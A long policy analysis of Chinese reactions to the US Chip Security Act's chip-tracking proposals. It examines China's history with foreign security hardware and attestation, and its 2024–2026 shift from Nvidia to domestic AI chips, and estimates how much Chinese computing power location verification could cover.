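On 15 August, CGTN published a milder article, *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms* (Durdu, 2025). It accepted that the bill was "rooted in legitimate national security concerns" but objected to building surveillance into the chip. Durdu noted that American agencies had hidden trackers in some shipments, and argued that they could therefore enforce export rules without altering the hardware. The editors described Durdu as a doctoral student at China Foreign Affairs University whose views were not necessarily CGTN's, so the article is weak evidence of Chinese policy. Still, a Chinese state outlet was willing to print an argument that separates checking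 where chips go from controlling what is inside them.

Zeng's Xinhua commentary drew no such distinction. Zeng treated the hidden trackers, including some inside Dell servers with Nvidia chips in 2024, as further proof of an American "surveillance empire", and warned that buyers would go elsewhere if they came to see US chips as "Trojan horses". But the commentary ended by presenting China as ready to resume "orderly imports", settle genuine security problems through dialogue and take part in global AI governance. Such endings are conventional in Xinhua commentaries and not binding, but Zeng did not extend the attack on American tracking to international oversight of AI.

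### Commentators and the fear of dependence

Chinese commentators went further than the regulator. According to Asia Times, the technology columnist Wang Xinxi wrote that Nvidia "may have already added" location tracking. Wang's only stated reason was that Nvidia's chips have encrypted data areas where a backdoor would be possible. Chen Kai, a writer in Fujian, argued that Chinese firms should stop using the H20 if it had any security flaw, and that companies with Chinese chips would win in the end.

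Much of this discussion was about dependence on the United States more than tracking. According to ThePrint, a widely read post on the microblogging site Weibo claimed that Washington had allowed H20 sales only because Chinese firms were close to breakthroughs of their own. Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the Global Times, also thought the decision was a response to the growing strength of companies such as Huawei. Another commentator compared the H20 to a lock whose seller has kept the master key. People who held these views had reason to distrust the chip before they heard of the Chip Security Act, though the Act made the master key comparison easier to believe.

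### How the charges compare with the bill

Cotton's original Senate bill gave Beijing more to object to than the later versions do. Besides mandating location verification, it required the Commerce Department to work with the Pentagon to study other mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If Commerce judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them for new exports.

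An obvious way to modify a smuggled chip's functionality is to disable it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American opponent of the bill, concluded from the same passage that chipmakers would in effect have to install a kill switch. Zeng's claim that the bill could "potentially allow remote disabling" was therefore a fair reading of the text Cotton had introduced, provided the word "potentially" is kept. But Zeng left out that the passage applied only to illicitly acquired chips, whereas Nvidia was selling the H20 to China with Washington's permission.

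| Charge | Who made it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| US lawmakers want exported chips to be trackable | CAC | The original bill required location verification |
| Manufacturers would have to embed trackers in chips | Zeng | Partly the bill, which required a mechanism but allowed software as well as hardware |
| Chips without an export licence would not start | Global Times, citing Foster | Foster's separate boot-lock idea, which the bill left out |
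| The bill could lead to remote disabling | Zeng | The study of ways to modify smuggled chips, which Commerce could then require |
| The H20 has a backdoor for remote shutdown | Yuyuan Tantian | No published evidence |

Unlike the others, the last charge concerns a chip that already existed. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after Washington tightened its export rules in late 2023, well before Cotton proposed his bill in May 2025. The bill, which was the CAC's first ground, gave a reason to worry about future chips, but it was not evidence of what Nvidia had put in the H20 or whether that chip was safe.

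American drafters were dropping the idea of disabling chips before the CAC acted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement for the whole text, is dated 15 July 2025. It seems to delete the item on modifying smuggled chips, and it adds the clause on kill switches and geofencing that Huizenga's amendment later kept. The clause can't have been a concession to the CAC, because the CAC didn't summon Nvidia until 16 days later. The draft may not have been public at the time, so the CAC can't be blamed for ignoring the clause.

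The original bill also asked Commerce to study "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is being used to compute. An AI agreement might need this kind of check. If Beijing had been looking for signs that export enforcement and treaty verification were merging, this phrase would have been the obvious one to attack, but neither Zeng nor the Global Times reporters mentioned it. By June 2026, Huizenga's amendment no longer listed workload verification among the required studies.

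### Beijing's best case

Even if Nvidia told the truth and no H20 has ever contained a backdoor, a Chinese buyer would have good reason to worry about the bill, because a foreign government would decide what the chips must do and could later change those requirements. The bill's original text let the Commerce Department add mechanisms to serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" it considered appropriate. Few governments would want a rival to have that power over computers in their own data centres, and the US itself restricted Huawei's equipment in 2019 over fears of backdoors.

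The chip's functions can also change after the sale. *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (Ma and Wu, 2025), a Global Times article on ways of installing backdoors, quoted Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360. Zhou considered software backdoors easier to install than hardware ones because they need no change to the chip. AI chip drivers are complex and updated so often that checking every update thoroughly is difficult, so somebody could add malicious code long after an inspector had approved the original product. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, added that Nvidia keeps its key drivers and firmware closed, which slows independent checks further.

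Some of the article's examples are less convincing. Zhou suggested that a driver could work out a device's location from nearby Wi-Fi signals, but servers in data centres seldom use Wi-Fi. Analysts at QiAnXin, another security company, described a start-up program that would check a chip's location or licence before allowing it to run at full power. This is technically plausible and similar to Foster's boot lock, but nobody in the article reported finding such a program in an H20. 360 and QiAnXin also sell protection against such threats.

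The argument about updates is stronger than these examples, and it still applies to the later bill. Huizenga's amendment does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware, so pings would likely rely on software and firmware, the parts of a chip that its maker can most easily alter from abroad.

A cautious Chinese operator can partly protect itself by keeping the chips on a network with no outside connection, which blocks remote commands, and by testing updates before installing them. The amendment would also apply new mechanisms to chips when they are exported and would not order Nvidia to update those already in China. However, the operator's precautions take time, are inconvenient, and don't help against a function that was present from the start. The underlying objection is that one government alone controls the rules and one of its companies controls the software. A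 verification system that the two governments designed together could avoid both problems, so even if Beijing's strongest argument against the mandate is right, Beijing might still accept such a system.

### What officials said in 2026

In June 2026, Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian responded to an American move to close loopholes in the chip rules. Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) reports that the spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls in the name of national security and harming Chinese companies.

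The most relevant statement came in July, after reports that the Senate would put the Chip Security Act and the two other chip bills in its defence bill. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the legislation. Liu told Washington to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, and warned against arbitrary damage to supply chains. The remarks quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) don't mention backdoors, tracking or the security of Chinese users.

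In November the foreign ministry took a similar line on a new American rule that requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun called such measures economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of American law to control business abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule concerns licences, so Guo had no particular reason to raise backdoors.

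The 2026 statements are poor evidence that Beijing had dropped the backdoor charge. The embassy was responding to three bills at once, and a complaint about trade applied to all of them. A complaint about backdoors would have applied only to the tracking bill, not to the ban on Blackwell sales or the limits on chipmaking equipment. The 2026 statements also came from diplomats and trade officials, whereas the 2025 accusation came from the CAC, which is responsible for data security.

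Chinese officials and state media seem to have said little in 2026 about the Chip Security Act on its own. If the act becomes law, the CAC would have a much better argument than it had in July 2025, because it could cite an American law requiring a security mechanism for the chips that Nvidia sells to Chinese customers, rather than what some lawmakers had called for.

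## How China treated foreign security hardware before 2025

The claim that American tracking plans discredited hardware verification in China holds only if those plans made China more distrustful than it already was. By 2024, Chinese regulators had spent 25 years limiting foreign control of security technology. They were especially strict about chips that hold secret keys, which attestation depends on.

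### Encryption rules from 1999 to 2008

In 1999 China's State Council restricted the research, production, sale and use of encryption products. US Embassy Beijing (2008) reported, in a diplomatic cable that later leaked, that a 2003 rule would have required Wi-Fi equipment to use Chinese encryption algorithms, but China suspended it indefinitely after fierce foreign opposition. The embassy also reported that the government told foreign companies in 2006 and 2007 to register the encryption products they used in China, and then proposed compulsory testing for 13 kinds of security product, such as firewalls and secure routers, even for sales to private firms.

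In May 2008, Qiang Zhijun, the director of the state encryption agency, told American trade officials that the testing plan would allow products to use foreign algorithms if the algorithms were public and the products passed Chinese tests, including a source code review in dedicated laboratories. His account suggests that Beijing wanted to inspect foreign technology more than to exclude it. However, he had a reason to make the rule sound mild to a trading partner, and China treated security chips more harshly.

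### China's own version of the Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip found in most business computers. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body founded by AMD, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, writes its specification. When the computer starts, each piece of software takes a digital fingerprint of the next piece before running it, and the TPM stores the fingerprints. The TPM can later sign them with a secret key, so that someone elsewhere can check which software the computer loaded. Hardware verification of AI agreements would use the same kind of check, called attestation.

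Shen Changxiang, a computer scientist who has advised China's internet regulator, was a leading Chinese advocate of trusted computing. In a Chinese-language survey of information security, Shen and colleagues (2007) called it a new worldwide trend in the field. They listed several weaknesses, including that the fingerprints cover only what a computer loads at startup, but noted that Chinese products had the same problem. They also wrote that China's trusted computers must use a Chinese root chip, and that this chip must use Chinese cryptography. Shen seems to have kept this view. A blog post by the head of the Chinese security vendor ZoTrus (2023) reports a speech in which Shen named trusted computing, Chinese certificates and Chinese devices as the three bottom lines of the country's cryptographic sovereignty.

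China issued specifications for its own chip, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), in December 2007. The TCM does the same job as a TPM but uses Chinese algorithms. A 2012 standard, which Code of China sells in translation, specifies SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encrypting data. Like a TPM, each TCM has its own identity key, the endorsement key. The two chips managed their keys differently, and according to *Design of Compatibility Scheme on TCM Software Stack*, a Chinese engineering paper, programs written for one could not use the other without changes. The paper proposed a software layer to translate between them. *A New Type Trusted Platform Module*, by another Chinese team, described a chip that met both standards. Chinese engineers were copying and improving the foreign technique, which they probably would not have done if they objected to attestation itself.

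ICMC's *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), slides from a cryptography conference in Washington, states that companies needed certification from the Chinese authorities to sell or use a product whose main function was encryption. It gives TPM chips as an example and states that the law allowed no foreign encryption products. The rule did not affect software or firmware, so it targeted the foreign device rather than its function.

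### What TPM 2.0 changed

Version 1.2 of the TPM became an international standard in 2009. It fixed the cryptographic algorithms, requiring every chip to support RSA, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and SHA-1, which the US National Security Agency had designed. The Trusted Computing Group (2009) announced the standard without listing national votes, so the announcement doesn't show whether China opposed it.

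TPM 2.0 let chipmakers choose from a range of algorithms. Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) calls this "cryptographic agility" and presents it mainly as a way to replace an algorithm that turns out to be weak. The choice also let China use its own algorithms. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023), which lists the algorithms a TPM may use, includes China's SM2, SM3 and SM4 and refers to Chinese national standards for two of them. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists China among 23 countries that voted to approve the text, along with the United States and Russia.

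| | TPM 1.2 | TCM | TPM 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the specification | Trusted Computing Group | Chinese authorities | Trusted Computing Group |
| Who chose the cryptography | The specification fixed RSA and SHA-1 | China fixed its national algorithms | The chipmaker, from a list that includes Chinese algorithms |
| Who could make a chip for the Chinese market | Only makers with Chinese certification | Chinese companies | Only makers with Chinese certification, as of 2015 |
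| Where the identity key is | In the chip, usually with a certificate from the maker | In the chip | In the chip, usually with a certificate from the maker |

The last two rows matter more than the choice of algorithm. Some makers create a TPM's secret identity key outside the chip and load it during production. A dishonest maker could keep a copy and use it to forge the chip's reports, even if the chip used Chinese algorithms. To guard against this, a buyer needs a maker it trusts or some way to watch the key being created. TPM 2.0 allowed a Chinese company to build a chip to the international specification, with Chinese algorithms and keys that no foreigner had handled.

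Some Chinese organisations took part in the international project. In May 2016 the trusted computing section of China's security standards committee and the Trusted Computing Group jointly held a conference in Beijing. The conference programme (Trusted Computing Group, *2016 International Trusted Computing and Cloud Security Summit*, 2016) includes a talk by the Chinese chip company NationZ on support for Chinese algorithms in TPM 2.0. That month the Trusted Computing Group also announced that Huawei had joined its board, where Lenovo already had a seat. *The Strategy of TC 3.0* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which argues for a Chinese approach to "active defense", shows that Chinese researchers also continued with a separate national programme.

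China therefore seems to have rejected foreign control of the security chip, not attestation itself. The 2015 vote is only modest support for this, since it committed Beijing to little. An international standard doesn't oblige a country to buy anyone's chips, and the conference slides from five months after the vote described the ban on foreign encryption products. China's decision to build and standardise its own attestation chip is much better evidence.

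China may instead have banned foreign TPMs to protect domestic companies. CSIS's *National Security and China's Information Security Standards* argues that a related set of security rules shielded much of Chinese industry from foreign competition, even if some of the security concerns were valid. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), another Washington think tank, describes encryption as an early test bed for China's efforts to replace foreign technology. The ban fits both the security and commercial motives. If the commercial one was stronger, the ban is weaker evidence of how China would respond to verification in a future AI agreement, because verification equipment would not compete with Chinese products for customers.

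### Windows and the limits of concessions

China's treatment of Microsoft Windows suggests that giving Beijing more control can make a foreign product acceptable, though perhaps not for long. On 16 May 2014 the central government's procurement office banned Windows 8 from new government computers without giving a reason. Beijing Review (2014) reported that Ni Guangnan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, was worried about the system's built-in antivirus software, which frequently scanned users' computers.

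RTHK's *剖析中央禁裝Windows 8* (2014), an analysis from Hong Kong's public broadcaster, connected the Windows 8 ban with Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance. It also recalled that in 2008 Microsoft made the screens of Chinese computers go black if their copies of Windows XP failed an anti-piracy check. Microsoft had a legitimate complaint about piracy, and the measure did not disable the computers. But 17 years before the Chip Security Act, Chinese users had seen an American company check a licence and then alter their machines remotely.

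Microsoft responded to the ban with a special edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government. Microsoft (2017) said this edition let the government use its own encryption algorithms and manage updates and the data that the system sent out. That dealt with most of the technical objections. But on 26 December 2023 the state testing agency published a list of approved processors for government computers, and it included no foreign suppliers. Fortune (2024) reported that Beijing also wanted its departments to phase out Windows. A foreign chip company could apply for approval, but it would have to hand over its complete research documentation and code.

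The US put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. The Carnegie Endowment reports that China responded by redoubling its efforts to build supply chains it could control. The blacklist gave China a reason to avoid American products even if they contained no hidden functions, because the US could cut off the supply, a risk that greater control over a product's encryption and updates doesn't remove.

### Micron in 2023 and Intel in 2024

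The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023. On 21 May it announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" cybersecurity problems and endangered the supply chain of China's critical information infrastructure, which includes telecommunications, energy and finance. Operators of this infrastructure had to stop buying them. The CAC published no technical evidence, and Micron's finance chief told investors that the company did not know what the concerns were. Micron later estimated that it could lose about half its sales to companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China.

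Memory chips store data and do not normally perform attestation, so China would be unlikely to start a campaign against security hardware with them. The CAC's review of Micron also came less than six months after the US blacklisted Yangtze Memory, Micron's Chinese competitor. Retaliation is at least as plausible a motive as a security problem found in the chips, and because the CAC published no findings, nobody outside it can tell which was the reason.

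The complaint against Intel was more detailed. On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body with close links to the CAC, called for a security review of Intel's products. It alleged that they had frequent vulnerabilities, poor reliability and backdoors. Most of its evidence was already public, including the Downfall flaw, which a Google researcher had found, and crashes in some recent desktop processors, which Intel had acknowledged.

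The association's backdoor charge was about the Management Engine, a small computer inside Intel's chipsets that runs separately from the main processor and lets companies manage their machines remotely. In 2017, Russian researchers found that Intel had added an undocumented setting for a US government security programme that turned most of the engine off. The association argued that this let US agencies protect themselves while everyone else's computers stayed exposed. A foreign government could reasonably resent not having been told about the setting, but a way to switch off a risky component is not evidence that anyone has used the component to spy. Intel replied that it put product safety first and would stay in touch with the authorities. The CAC did not announce a review before the end of the year.

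### How much distrust a tracking bill could add

The CAC's 2025 accusation against Nvidia repeated an earlier charge. Before any member of Congress introduced a chip tracking bill, China had barred foreign TPMs and removed foreign processors from its government procurement list, and a Chinese industry body had accused Intel of installing backdoors. The Micron case shows that the CAC could act against an American chip without an American law to prompt it and without publishing a reason.

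But Chinese distrust varied by sector. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China's Encryption Law, which took effect in 2020, surprised many observers by relaxing controls on commercial encryption while treating state secrets and critical infrastructure separately. The processor list applied to government computers, and the Micron ban applied to critical infrastructure. Private cloud companies could still buy American AI chips in large numbers, so a tracking bill could increase distrust more among them than in the government.

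An AI agreement would probably need verification in some of China's most sensitive data centres, where the rules against foreign equipment were already strict. If Beijing would have refused an American root of trust there in 2024, the tracking bill can't have caused the refusal. The bill could still have made Beijing more suspicious of a device that China had helped to design, but the TPM history gives little reason to expect this, since China kept working with trusted computing while it excluded the foreign chips.

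### Where the comparison with a treaty breaks down

A TPM mostly serves the computer's owner. It protects the owner's keys and can warn of tampering, and its reports often go to the owner's own IT department. Other parties can ask for reports too, so some Western critics feared that film and music companies would use TPMs to police their customers. Verification of an AI agreement would be closer to what those critics feared, because a rival government would read the reports.

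China could choose the TCM's cryptography, make the chip and control the keys because no American had to trust what the chip reported. Under an agreement, Washington would also have to rely on a chip's reports, and it would distrust a purely Chinese chip for the same reasons that Beijing distrusts a purely American one. Some researchers therefore propose roots of trust that the two sides would design together.

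Even a chip that both sides trusted would have to send a foreign government information about Chinese data centres, and China did not agree to anything similar in any of these cases. Its support for TPM 2.0 is evidence that it can accept attestation on terms it helped to set, but not that it would let the US government read the results.

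## Why China shifted to domestic AI chips, and what that leaves to track

Before US export controls, Nvidia had about 95 per cent of its market in China, according to Jensen Huang in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it had 34 per cent, and in November it stopped shipping Hopper chips there, the generation that includes the H20 and H200. US tracking proposals probably caused little of this fall, although the third step of the discrediting claim is that they caused a good part of it. Beijing was steering companies towards domestic chips before the Chip Security Act existed, and it let in some American chips while Congress was advancing the bill. The shift still matters for verification because a US law can't make Huawei chips report their location.

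### From the H20 to the state-funded data centres

In September 2024, eight months before the Chip Security Act was introduced, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators were advising companies to avoid the H20 and buy domestic AI chips. Officials stopped short of a ban because they didn't want to handicap China's own AI developers.

Washington cut off sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. That month the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting and that regulators moved against the H20 partly in response. Tom's Hardware also reports that the authorities told companies to stop ordering the chip. The CAC's summons of Nvidia and the private notices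 of August 2025 came in the same weeks.

Nvidia also made the RTX Pro 6000D for the Chinese market. In mid-September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders, although several had planned to buy tens of thousands. Regulators had asked Chinese chipmakers to compare their products with Nvidia's. The regulators concluded that the domestic chips matched or beat the Nvidia chips that US rules allowed into China.

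In October, Chinese customs officers began inspecting chip shipments at major ports, according to the Financial Times. They first checked that companhad stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, then extended the inspections to advanced chips smuggled in against US rules. The checks therefore helped enforce US export controls, though China had its own reasons for them.

In early November, Reuters reported the broadest measure, a requirement that new data centres with any state funding use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed, or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on projects further along case by case.

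### The H200 in 2026

Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The formal rule followed on 13 January 2026. According to Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, it required the chips to pass through a US testing laboratory, where the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, and capped total shipments to China at half of those to American users. They also cite an estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, so Beijing was now deciding on a much better chip than the ones it had discouraged.

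China's position on H200 imports changed within weeks. In mid-January, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted. Late that month, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand, mostly for three large internet companies. According to press reports that Tang and Tran cite, officials were approving imports selectively, in some cases on condition that the buyer also bought domestic chips under a "70:30" ratio. The reports also said officials had cautioned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary.

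By May, Washington had licensed about 10 Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

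Beijing eased its restrictions in August, and ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Every purchase still needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that regulators wanted companies to put most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

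Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about 12 per cent of what the US licences allowed. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company's forecast included no further sales of these products to China. China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

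### Market shares and domestic output

Chinese chipmakers shipped 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to the market researcher IDC. Fudan University puts their share of the domestic market at more than 41 per cent, which implies a market of about 4 million chips. By July 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported that the domestic share had passed half.

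Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) attributes the fall to US restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips and the need for Chinese approval to import Nvidia's chips. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000, and had 28 per cent of the market. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3.

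It is unclear which products make up Nvidia's 678,000 chips. They can't be mainly H200s, since hardly any had arrived by July, and Beijing had been discouraging the H20 for almost a year. Huang had also told investors that Nvidia's share in China was zero. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a report from a Chinese news portal, IDC did not say which products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which the US bans from China. If they did, part of Nvidia's 34 per cent share consists of smuggled chips. The market shares therefore don't reliably show how many chips entered China through channels that a tracking mandate could reach.

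Counting chips also makes Chinese production look larger than it is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI processor. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, it could remain at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output through 2028. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030.

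China is buying mostly domestic chips even though its chipmakers are far from able to meet demand for computing power. That shortage makes it possible to test why Beijing has restricted foreign chips.

### Tracking or industrial policy

If fear of tracking had driven the restrictions, Beijing should have tightened them after the tracking proposals appeared, spared chips that the proposals didn't cover, and relaxed them when the proposals stalled. A policy of building up Chinese chipmakers would instead discourage the use of all foreign AI chips, except where domestic supply fell short.

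| Event | Fear of tracking | Industrial policy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024: advice to avoid the H20 | Poor fit, eight months before the bill | Fits |
| August 2025: notices against the H20 | Fits | Fits |
| November 2025: domestic chips only in state-funded data centres | Weak fit, as the bill was making no progress | Fits |
| January 2026: first H200 approvals | Fits, if Beijing thought the bill had stalled | Fits, if domestic chips were short |
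| August 2026: first sizeable H200 deliveries | Poor fit, as Congress was advancing the bill | Fits, if domestic chips were short |

The September 2024 guidance is the best single piece of evidence because it came before the US tracking mandates, so they can't have caused it. American think tanks had been discussing security functions on chips since at least the start of that year, and a well-informed Chinese official could already have worried about them. But that discussion was in research papers, and the regulators said their aim was to get companies to buy Chinese chips.

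By August 2026, the Chip Security Act had cleared a House committee and was a candidate for inclusion in the defence bill. If Beijing was restricting imports because of tracking, it had more reason than ever to refuse the H200, yet that month it let in the first sizeable shipments. The quantities were small at first, and Beijing may have sent most of the chips to Hong Kong as a security precaution as well as to protect mainland chipmakers. Even so, the decision to let in more chips is evidence against the tracking explanation.

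The bill's lack of progress between July 2025 and March 2026 is weaker evidence, even though Beijing added several restrictions in those months. A Chinese official could still have expected tracking to be introduced, whether or not the bill passed. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring tracking in July 2025, and Nvidia was developing its own location software.

It is hard to test whether Beijing spared untracked chips. American companies design nearly all the foreign AI chips that China might buy, so a rule against tracked chips would hit almost the same products as one against foreign chips. The RTX Pro 6000D comes closest to a test. Nvidia designed it to stay below the export-licence limits, so the bill might not have covered it, but the CAC still told companies to cancel their orders. Tang and Tran also report that Nvidia's location software appeared to work only on Blackwell-class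 chips. The H20 and H200 are from the older Hopper generation, so Beijing was holding up chips that Nvidia apparently couldn't yet locate with that software.

Chinese companies' continued demand for American chips is further evidence against the tracking explanation. After the CAC publicly warned about the H20, companies still planned to buy tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds, and ByteDance and Tencent took H200s once regulators let them. Fortune (2026) cites a survey of 60 executives at Chinese companies in which Nvidia's products remained popular. Beijing used customs inspections to stop companies from buying American chips, which would have been unnecessary if the tracking proposals had destroyed trust in them.

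Security concerns still played some part. Fudan University argues that the requirement to send H200s through the United States for testing heightened Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. Those fears are reasonable, because the American government could have accessed the chips before they reached the customer. However, the requirement comes from a licensing rule meant to collect a tariff, not from the Chip Security Act, so the chips would still go through the United States if Congress dropped the Act.

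### Insult, bargaining and chip quality

Lutnick's remark may explain why regulators acted in the summer of 2025. It doesn't explain the guidance of 2024, and it seems too slight a reason for a rule on state-funded data centres or for customs checks that also covered smuggled chips. It probably had such an effect because a US cabinet member was boasting of making Chinese developers dependent, which confirmed an existing fear. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, notes that Xi Jinping told leading scientists in 2018 that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". Washington had just sanctioned the Chinese telecoms company ZTE.

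Trade bargaining is harder to rule out. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law, while Chinese and American negotiators were meeting in Madrid. The H200 deliveries in August 2026 came about a month before Xi's planned visit to the United States. Tang and Tran think Beijing may treat H200 imports as leverage in wider negotiations.

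But a government bargaining over chips should want something in return for buying them, or want the chips themselves. After the May summit, Trump said that China had not approved the H200 "because they chose not to" and that it wanted to develop its own. The requests that Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai in July also suggest this. Chinese participants most often asked the United States to take companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. They also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which would help China produce more chips of its own design, but they did not ask for more H200s. Bargaining may have affected the timing of the approvals, but it doesn't explain the general shift to domestic chips.

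Chinese judgments of quality fit the record better, at least for the weaker chips. In September 2025 regulators believed that domestic chips had caught up with what Nvidia could legally sell in China, so refusing the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D seemed to be little loss. The H200 was harder to refuse on quality. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the international leaders, and one called them "less than H100". If quality had been the only consideration, Beijing would have welcomed the H200. Instead it rationed the chip, as a government would if it needed more computing power but feared that easy access to good foreign chips would take customers from Huawei. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's study of location checks, interprets Beijing's refusals similarly, according to Technopolis News.

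The United States also caused much of the shift directly by blocking sales. It banned the best chips in 2022 and 2023 and the H20 for three months in 2025, and it did not license the H200 until 2026. Each ban created demand for Chinese chips and made the next American offer look less reliable. Export controls probably did a great deal to turn China towards domestic chips, while a tracking bill that Congress had not yet passed can have added only a little.

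### How much computing power would report

Under the Chip Security Act, location checks would cover US-designed chips that exporters ship after the rules take effect. The share of a country's computing power that such checks reach is its coverage:

coverage = share of computing power on US-designed chips × share of that power on chips that report

Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power. US-designed chips supply 60 units, and a quarter of those 60 units are on chips that report. Coverage, the share of all computing power on chips that report, is 0.60 × 0.25, or 15 per cent. The country then adds 50 units of domestic chips and buys nothing from the United States. US-designed chips now supply 60 of its 150 units, or 40 per cent, and coverage falls to 10 per cent even though the same chips still report.

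Both shares have to be measured in computing power, because a count of chips can mislead. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but in raw speed they equal only about 224,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Raw speed is also an imperfect measure, because the H20 has unusually fast memory and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models.

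ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power China had before H200s began to arrive in quantity. The table gives its central figures, in H100-equivalents.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | What the Act would show |
|---|---|---|
| US-designed chips bought legally | 460,000 | Nothing, since exporters shipped them before the Act |
| Smuggled US-designed chips | 452,000 | Nothing, for the same reason |
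| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | Nothing |
| Chips abroad that Chinese firms use remotely | 1,026,000 | The location of newly exported chips, but not the user |

The chips inside China have the combined computing power of about 1.8 million H100s, half of it from US-designed chips. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, none of these chips would have to report, so coverage would start at zero and stay there as long as Nvidia sent no new chips to China.

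If Nvidia offered location software for every chip China had bought legally, and every Chinese owner installed it and kept the chip connected, half of the computing power on US-designed chips would report its location. Coverage of the existing stock would then be at most 0.50 × 0.50, or 25 per cent. Excluding the A100s and A800s, which predate the Hopper generation and may lack the necessary security hardware, lowers that limit to about 20 per cent.

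Smuggling is the largest uncertainty within China. ChinaTalk gives a range of 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100-equivalents, which would put the upper limit on coverage between 30 and 17 per cent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and press investigations to estimate how many chips left legitimate supply chains, and reports on Chinese dealers to estimate how many reached the black market. Combining the two, it estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would put the limit at 23 per cent. More smuggling increases the share of Chinese computing power on US-designed chips but reduces coverage because the extra chips don't report.

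Even a security mechanism would not show where in China future smuggled chips were, information that an agreement on AI would require. Exporters would have to add the mechanism before shipping the chips to, say, Malaysia, but a smuggler would disconnect the chips, and they would stop sending signals.

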